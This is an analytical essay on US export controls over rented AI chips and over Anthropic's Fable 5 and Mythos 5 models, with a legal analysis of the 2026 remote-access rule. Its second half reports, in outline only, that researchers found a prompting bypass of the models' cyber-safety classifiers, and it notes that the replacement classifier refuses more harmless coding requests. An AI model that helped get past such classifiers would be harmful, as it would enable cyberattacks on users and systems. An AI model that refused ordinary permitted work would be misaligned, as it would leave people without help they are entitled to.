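Under the October 2023 chip rule, a supplier needed a license to sell H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, because the chips were "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. But if a Malaysian company bought the H100s and rented their computing capacity to the same subsidiary, the subsidiary did not receive the chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the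 EAR," because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology.

Renting chips can be nearly as useful as owning them for training a model. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* (2025) describes a Chinese company whose engineers reportedly took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centers with American chips. They planned to develop AI models there and bring them back to China.

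Renting out chips leaves the United States with more control than reselling them. A data center operator can cut off a customer, and the US government can deny the operator more chips, but it can do little about a server already in China. However, a customer that has finished training a model still has the model after being cut off.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on January 15, 2025, dealt with both problems by limiting how much computing power most countries could import. It required a license for the most advanced chips everywhere in the world and then relaxed the requirement for some destinations. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets out its three groups of countries:

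- **Close partners.** Companies in 18 allied countries could buy unlimited quantities without a license, unless they or their parent companies had their headquarters in an embargoed country.
- **Embargoed countries.** BIS would presume denial for 23 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and for Macau. The same presumption applied to companies headquartered there, even if the chips were going somewhere else.
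- **All other countries.** Each had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country that gave the United States satisfactory security commitments could have its allowance increased by up to 100 percent.

The last group included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A customer in one of these countries could also buy chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

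Larger projects depended on data center validated end user status, which BIS could grant to operators it had vetted. The rule had two versions of this status. A "universal" validated end user could build in many countries but faced limits on how much of its computing power it placed in each region, while a "national" one received an allowance for a particular country. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that national approval could give one company more than six times the computing power otherwise available to its whole country. Companies without approval would have had to compete for the computing power the country was allowed.

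The quotas would have limited the number of chips available for resale or rental even if BIS never found out who was using them. They would also have kept most of the largest data centers in the United States and allied countries. But they would have restricted buyers with no connection to China. Poland, a NATO ally, had the same default allowance as countries with much weaker ties to the United States.

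### Why Commerce did not enforce it

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. Under Secretary Kessler told BIS's enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

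The diplomatic objection was a good argument against national quotas, particularly quotas on allies such as Poland. It was a weaker argument against limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, and the administration did not introduce those limits for another 18 months.

BIS issued a warning about rentals on the day of the announcement. Its new policy statement required suppliers to treat a data center's plan to use the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country as a red flag. But the concern was that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such a model. The statement left unclear whether a Malaysian operator could help a Chinese company train an ordinary commercial chatbot.

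Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 license requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or a D5 country, a group that includes China. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the requirement by having a subsidiary abroad buy the chips, but BIS did not resolve whether the subsidiary could rent them.

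### Agreements with Gulf states and the export program

After dropping the quotas, the administration negotiated with some governments individually. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate data centers there. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion of American technology. During the same trip, Nvidia and the Saudi state-backed company Humain announced a sale that would begin with 18,000 Blackwell chips.

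In November 2025, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. If each chip counts as one B300 processor with a TPP of 54,000, each company's allowance is about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the default allowance that the AI Diffusion Rule had set for an entire country.

BIS later wrote some of the UAE's privileges into its regulations. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that, since July 2026, BIS has presumed approval for most applications to send advanced chips to the country. Suppliers do not need a license if BIS has listed the recipient and every end user as approved. These privileges do not override restrictions on how the chips are used, so an Emirati data center that rents them to a Chinese company is still subject to the November 2026 rule.

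Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, promotes exports to a wider group of countries. It gave Commerce 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program and invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages. Each package includes chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each proposal must name its target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centers. Commerce launched the program in October 2025 by asking industry how it should work.

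Federal agencies can support the packages that Commerce selects, including with loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance. The order does not exempt these packages from export controls, so a company may get federal support for a project and still need a BIS license for its chips. The program is meant to get other countries to choose American systems over Chinese ones, whereas the quotas limited how much American hardware most countries could have.

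### Section 744.24

BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, 2026. It took effect three days later, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country groups, the data center approvals and a control on AI model weights. BIS justified the new controls by citing the use of advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure and upset military balances, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

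The main addition, Section 744.24 of the EAR, covers any data center that provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to such a data center. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no license exceptions apply.

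Section 744.24 applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data center can be in any foreign country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries. Data centers in the United States fall outside the section because chips installed there have not been exported, so Chinese companies can still rent chips in Texas. The 2024 cloud proposal would have made American providers report some of these customers, but it never became final.

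**Knowledge.** As elsewhere in the EAR, a supplier has "knowledge" of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. To show that it lacked knowledge, the supplier has to obtain information on how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, and the supplier must resolve the problem before it ships.

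The control also applies to customers that are not Chinese themselves. In a passage quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS extends the control to customers that train models for a Chinese company, help to train them, or provide models to it. A supplier may therefore have to ask what a data center's customers are doing for their own customers, and the data center's operator may not know.

**Linked data centers.** BIS adds up the computing power at sites that share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. An operator therefore cannot stay below the limit by dividing its Chinese business among several buildings.

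A data center may have no Chinese customers when it buys its chips but take some on later. BIS treats the move to a restricted use as an in-country transfer, so whoever has the chips at that point needs a license, even if another company imported them. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn recipients about this. A foreign company also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into its own product. The EAR normally exempt some foreign products with little American content, but not when the seller knows the product is going to a restricted use.

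**Existing operators.** Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they may face "future export restrictions." The rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies on time but is still waiting for a decision on that date. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments already in transit.

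**Recommender systems.** The license requirement does not apply if the data center provides computing power only for commercial recommender systems and the supplier or operator reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as the next video in a social media feed. The exception covers systems designed and used exclusively for this purpose and excludes any that generate new content. A Chinese video company could use the exception for computers that recommend videos, but not if it also used those computers to train a chatbot.

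BIS can also use an is-informed letter to require a license when it thinks there is an unacceptable risk that chips will end up in a restricted data center.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center would exceed the 12,000,000 threshold with roughly 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758). A data center with newer chips would need fewer.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
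|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The count includes only the computing power available to the restricted customers. A data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold, while one with 800 would exceed it by renting them all to one Chinese company.

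The threshold is far below what developers use for frontier training. If each H100 performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second, 760 of them would take more than ten years to complete the 10^26 operations that triggered Biden's 2023 reporting requirement. Training a much smaller model with 10^24 operations would take them about 38 days. The rule therefore covers many projects far below the frontier, and BIS will have to decide which of them to allow.

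A low threshold makes it harder for a Chinese company to get a large amount of computing power by renting small amounts from many operators. But it could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers without exceeding the limit. It could use these chips to answer customers' questions or train several small models. Training one large model on all 7,000 chips would require the sites to exchange data constantly, so they would probably count as linked. The rule is therefore better at preventing large training runs than at limiting the total computing power that Chinese companies rent.

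### Licenses for five countries

A separate part of the rule addresses resale by requiring suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS says the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Suppliers already needed licenses for about 40 other countries.

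BIS also decides these applications case by case. It considers how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that if a country tolerates evasion, Commerce may impose import restrictions or put parties on the Entity List.

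Suppliers do not need this license if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. They must instead send BIS a monthly report that lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption makes it easier for American cloud companies than for local competitors to expand in Southeast Asia, which fits the administration's aim of exporting American-run AI systems.

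The relief applies only to the five-country requirement. WilmerHale points out that Section 744.24 has no exception for data centers that American companies operate abroad. An American cloud company could receive H100s in Malaysia without a license but would need one before renting 800 of them to a Chinese customer.

### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor with 2,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Singapore company. The Singapore company counts as a restricted customer because its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The 600 chips have an aggregate TPP of 9.5 million, so the operator does not need a license under Section 744.24 to keep serving the Singapore company.

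In January 2027 the tenant asks for 200 more chips, which would bring its total to 800 and its aggregate TPP to about 12.7 million, over the threshold. Although the H100s have been in Johor for years, renting out the extra 200 would be an in-country transfer, and the operator would need a license from BIS first. It would also need one if the 200 chips were at a linked site in Penang, or if another Chinese company rented them.

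Suppose the operator gets that license and then orders 500 B200s from a server maker for a Malaysian bank. The server maker needs a license because the destination is Malaysia. It also needs one under Section 744.24, which applies because of what the data center provides to Chinese companies, even if those companies won't use the new chips. Taking on a large Chinese tenant can therefore make it harder for an operator to buy chips for its other customers.

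The server maker will ask the operator how it screens its customers. If the operator refuses to answer because its contracts are confidential, BIS will presume that the server maker knows about the restricted use. The server maker must then resolve the doubt or get a license before it ships, and it may decide to sell to someone else.

If the tenant had rented 800 chips before the rule came out, the operator would have until February 17 to get a license. If an American company owned the data center, monthly reports would replace the Malaysian license, but the restrictions on serving the tenant would stay the same. The tenant could avoid those restrictions by using the chips only to rank videos or products, provided that someone reported the arrangement to BIS.

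### Did the 2023 rule already prohibit rentals?

BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. In its view, a chip was "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company bought it indirectly or was the main remote user of a data center, meaning it used more than 50 percent of the total computing power. BIS says companies that violated this requirement should report themselves.

A tenant can exceed the new threshold without triggering the 50 percent test. In the Johor example, a tenant with 800 of the 2,000 chips is over 12 million TPP but uses only 40 percent of the data center. If it rented 1,100 chips, its share would be 55 percent, and the supplier could have broken the 2023 rule if it knew about the arrangement when it shipped. As BIS states it, the test has no minimum size, so a much smaller data center with one large Chinese customer could also trigger it.

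The claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that computing services were not subject to the EAR. BIS could reply that it is regulating the shipment of the chips, not the service, and that a supplier can ship a chip for a company that will only use it remotely. This is a plausible reading of "for an entity," but BIS did not state it clearly while companies were building data centers for Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about those past projects "contestable."

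WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of the new controls. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. The bill has not passed. An agency can ask Congress to clarify a power it thinks it already has, so BIS's support for the bill does not settle the question, but an opponent would certainly cite it.

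BIS's authority is clearest over new shipments. It also has a good argument about later changes in how a data center uses its chips, since these fit ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer. The argument is weakest for an operator that was already serving a Chinese customer and has changed nothing. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would violate by continuing without a license. BIS can still threaten the operator's supply of new chips, which may be enough to make it comply.

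### Is it "AI Diffusion 2.0"?

Some lawyers call the new rule "AI Diffusion 2.0," including in Legal 500's article. Like the original AI Diffusion rule, it was a response to chips reaching China through third countries and affects data centers around the world, but the two rules limit different things.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License by destination | Worldwide, with exemptions for 18 close partners and some smaller orders | About 45 countries |
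| Main limit | Computing power that each country in the middle group could import | Computing power that a data center provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries |
| Size of limit | 790 million TPP per country by default | 12 million aggregate TPP per data center or linked group |
| Approved operators | Universal and national data center approvals | Those approvals abolished; separate list of approved recipients in the UAE |
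| Advantage for American companies | Access to universal approval | No destination license in the five added countries |
| Status | Never enforced | In force since November 19, 2026 |

The 2026 rule is much looser for a buyer in Poland, which can import as many chips as it can afford, with no national quota, as long as it does not rent too many of them to Chinese companies. The rule is stricter in practice for a Malaysian data center with a large Chinese tenant, because the operator may have to give up that tenant to keep buying chips. Under the 2025 rule, the 2,000 H100s in the Johor example would have used about 4 percent of Malaysia's default allowance.

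Several law firms compare the 12 million threshold with the 26.9 million TPP that a customer could buy each year under the earlier rule's exception for small orders. The new threshold is less than half the old limit, but it applies to computing power provided to Chinese companies, while the old limit applied to a customer's purchases. The lower number shows that BIS now pays attention to smaller amounts, but it doesn't show that BIS restricts all buyers more tightly.

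The label is therefore misleading about the central feature of the 2025 rule, rationing computing power among countries. The 2026 rule does much less harm to allies, but it is harder to enforce. BIS can enforce a quota by counting shipments, but under the new rule it has to rely on suppliers and foreign data centers to find out who is renting the chips and who owns those customers, and a Chinese company can conceal its identity by using an intermediary.

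### Reactions since November 2026

BIS distanced itself from the rule in its press release, saying the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this unprecedented and a possible sign of a breakdown in coordination between agencies, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. The rule appeared in Kessler's name, and his agency will decide the license applications. Since the rule gives few criteria for data center licenses, any disagreement between BIS and the other agencies could affect how many BIS grants.

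The Malaysian bank CIMB believes Malaysia has the most to lose among Southeast Asian countries. The country's data centers have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in the data center company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 percent during trading on November 17, the day after BIS released the rule.

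The longer-term effect may be much smaller. In CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption to data centers and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction would lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (2026), second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said that the country's largest data centers are run mostly by Western companies, which use them mainly for their own needs. If so, many of these companies could use the relief for US-headquartered companies.

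The Malaysian government told operators to comply and asked Washington what the rule required. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), the government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once it had official word. Malaysia had already begun requiring permits in July 2025 to export American AI chips or ship them through the country.

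Malaysia's experience also shows how difficult the customer checks will be. After the rule took effect, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said his ministry did not yet have details of data centers' customers in China. The government plans to make operators disclose how many controlled chips they have, but the bill may not reach parliament until 2027. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), analyst Royce Tan noted that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Operators that rent out only space and power to tenants who bring their own servers may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Under Section 744.24, that lack of information counts against anyone who wants to supply these operators.

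Holland & Knight's December 1 analysis mentions no amendment or further guidance from BIS. Legal 500's November 30 article lists three unsettled points: how BIS will judge data center applications, exactly what the recommender exception covers, and what happens to existing operators that do not get a license within 90 days. The comment period closes only 29 days before the 90-day deadline, so operators may have to decide whether to keep their Chinese customers before BIS settles these points.

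## Export controls applied to AI models

BIS first tried to put export controls on AI models in January 2025, when it required a license to export the weights of the largest closed models. It never enforced the requirement, which the remote access rule of November 2026 repealed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further, sending a private letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. Commerce lifted the restrictions after 18 days but reserved the right to reimpose them. It is still doubtful whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export.

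### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS created entry 4E091 of the Commerce Control List as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold for its reporting requirement.

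Weights are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that rivals can often find a model's basic design in published work or reverse engineer it, but new weights require another training run. Thieves can also send stolen weights anywhere in the world instantly, without moving physical goods as chip smugglers must. Developers would therefore have needed a license to send covered weights to any country, with an exception for companies from 18 close partners. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the entry also had its own foreign direct product rule, so weights produced abroad with American technology could need a license too.

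BIS exempted open-weight models. It also placed no new restrictions on access through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to a developer's model. A developer would have needed a license to copy its weights to a server in Warsaw, but not to let a customer in Warsaw use the model on a server in Texas.

Under the exemption for open weights, a developer would have needed permission to give its weights to one Polish company but not to publish them for everyone, including the Chinese military. The exemption followed BIS's general practice for open-weight models.

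In May 2025, Commerce chose not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had not repealed the rule when it acted against Anthropic a year later, so entry 4E091 was still in the regulations. The entry would not have helped Commerce stop customers from using a model, because BIS had written it to exclude such use.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cyber requests. The older model Opus 4.8 answers any request that a classifier blocks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

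Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. They asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details, according to a person close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

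Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company needed a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including a deemed export, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). American citizens and green card holders are not foreign persons under the EAR. The restriction therefore covered a student in Toronto, a French engineer working in Chicago on a visa, and some of Anthropic's own staff.

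Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans the letter did not cover. Its other models stayed available. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products faced both an outage and a legal problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that deemed exports could also occur if a company's internal tools passed a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model.

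On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners." According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he exempted those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement. He left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. He reserved the right to "adjust the scope of license requirements," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

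Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5. Commerce could check a short list of organizations that wanted Mythos 5, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5. In practice, access to Mythos 5 now depended less on nationality than on employer, since a foreign engineer at an approved organization could use it and an American at an unapproved one could not.

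Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on doing so.

### What the two sides said

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the fullest version of the administration's case, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and Commerce turned to export controls as a last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" was to blame. Several of the outlet's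 sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409.

Anthropic disputed most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The person close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also argued that Commerce's standard would stop almost every new release, because users can get around any developer's safeguards in some narrow way.

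On June 30 Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company had not mentioned on June 12. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight produced the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

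If Anthropic's tests are right, foreign hackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline, since they could get the same help from a Chinese model. But the tests cover only the results in Amazon's report, not how much further a skilled attacker could have pushed the same technique, which officials had to judge on June 12. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denies this, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the evidence.

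Some observers suspected a political motive. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while denying American models to the British.

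Other events that month suggest that the security concern was real. Officials also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and they dropped the restrictions on Anthropic within three weeks. But they made a request to OpenAI before the model's release, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

### The new safeguards and CAISI's tests

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also causes Fable 5 to refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

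Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the earlier safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." CAISI has not published its results, and White House officials told it that same month to stop publishing model assessments. The public therefore has only Anthropic's account, though Anthropic benefits from the verdict, and does not know how many attacks CAISI tried or whether it looked for new ones. If Anthropic reported the verdict accurately, it is awkward for Commerce, which had considered the earlier safeguards too weak to leave online.

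Anthropic made four commitments when it announced the withdrawal:

- It will give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic engineers will work alongside the government's testers.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and take part in the Treasury Department's vulnerability clearinghouse.
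- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists only three promises, in looser terms. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

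Anthropic would therefore find it harder to drop these promises than to stop participating in the voluntary review under Order 14409. If the commerce secretary decides that Anthropic has broken a promise, he can again threaten its access to foreign customers.

The company is also drafting a way to score bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much more a bypass lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes, and how easily other people could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would give officials a firmer basis for action than a phone call, but the companies writing it have an interest in setting a high threshold for intervention.

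### The grounds in Lutnick's letter

Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days later; the government had not released it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS issue an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick did not cite the more familiar power to send such letters over weapons of mass destruction, which lawyers had discussed before the letter was published.

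Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities support this fear but finds no precedent for applying this provision to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. A Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a third country, which Commerce could cite to defend the rule's scope. That risk supports restricting anonymous accounts, but it is a poor reason to bar a Canadian engineer who already works at Anthropic and might be needed to repair the safeguards.

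The other ground has a procedural problem. On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identified the models as an emerging technology. They also asked about the evidence for the military intelligence finding and whether models still on sale had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

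### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even a valid license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers. When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and only the customer's question and the model's answer cross the border. Commerce therefore had to treat the weights, access to the running model, or the answers as the export.

Model weights are the easiest case for export controls because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect only people who handle them, such as Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that this could keep out the people best able to fix the problem and, over time, make it hard for American developers to hire foreign talent.

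Remote access to AI models is the hardest case for Commerce and the one that mattered to customers. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The AI Diffusion Rule likewise did not restrict API access.

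The deemed export rule does not solve this problem. It covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, design or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Commerce could argue that if users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access amounts to gradually transferring the model. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points to the rule for object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. It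 is difficult to see why the similar possibility of distillation should make ordinary use of a model a deemed export.

Rozenshtein raises the third possibility, that some answers are controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a working attack might qualify if the relevant attack software is already subject to the EAR. This theory avoids the problem of release because the user receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular kinds of answers, and did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone use. A ban on every question, including requests for recipes, would make sense only if the safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides dispute.

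Treating access as an export could also undermine the control on Fable 5. The EAR exclude software that its owner has made widely available to the public. If giving someone access to Fable 5 counts as giving them the model, Anthropic could argue that it had already given the model to the public on June 9. Commerce would have to reply that customers never received the software, but that is also the main reason to doubt that access is an export. This argument would not help Anthropic with Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners.

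Commerce's authority looks reasonably good over model weights, arguable over specific dangerous answers, and weak over ordinary use of a model. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026, raises the same doubt about Commerce's authority over AI models as it does about its authority over rented chips.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claims the order goes beyond what ECRA allows. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. If a court agreed, the case would end without settling whether access is an export.

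### No published reason

Lutnick cited a legal risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence, but did not say which of the models' capabilities created that risk. Officials told Anthropic about the suspected bypass in calls, and the public learned of it from Anthropic, unnamed officials and a former adviser.

The government had some reason not to describe the bypass while Fable 5 was still online, since others might have copied it. That reason became much weaker within hours, when Anthropic shut the model down. Commerce could also have explained its standard without describing the technique. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps a developer must take to remove it, and how likely other models were to face similar restrictions.

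When Commerce lifted the controls, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department. The new classifier deals with the bypass, but the June 12 letter was about keeping foreign nationals out, and Anthropic announced no system for doing that.

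Other developers therefore cannot tell from the Anthropic case how capable a model must be, or how serious a bypass must be, before Commerce intervenes. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the technical features that worry it and list them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet covered by the control list. The threshold would then be public and apply to every developer, though BIS would first have to decide how to measure a model's cyber abilities.

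### A compulsory license beside a voluntary order

The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in Order 14409 applies only to the section that contains it, so Lutnick did not violate the order by acting under ECRA. The president could not have repealed ECRA by executive order, but he could have told Commerce not to use it on AI models.

An export license also differs from permission to release a model. Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans, and a developer that verified its customers' nationality could have complied without shutting down. If developers now build such checks, a future letter might cut off only foreigners.

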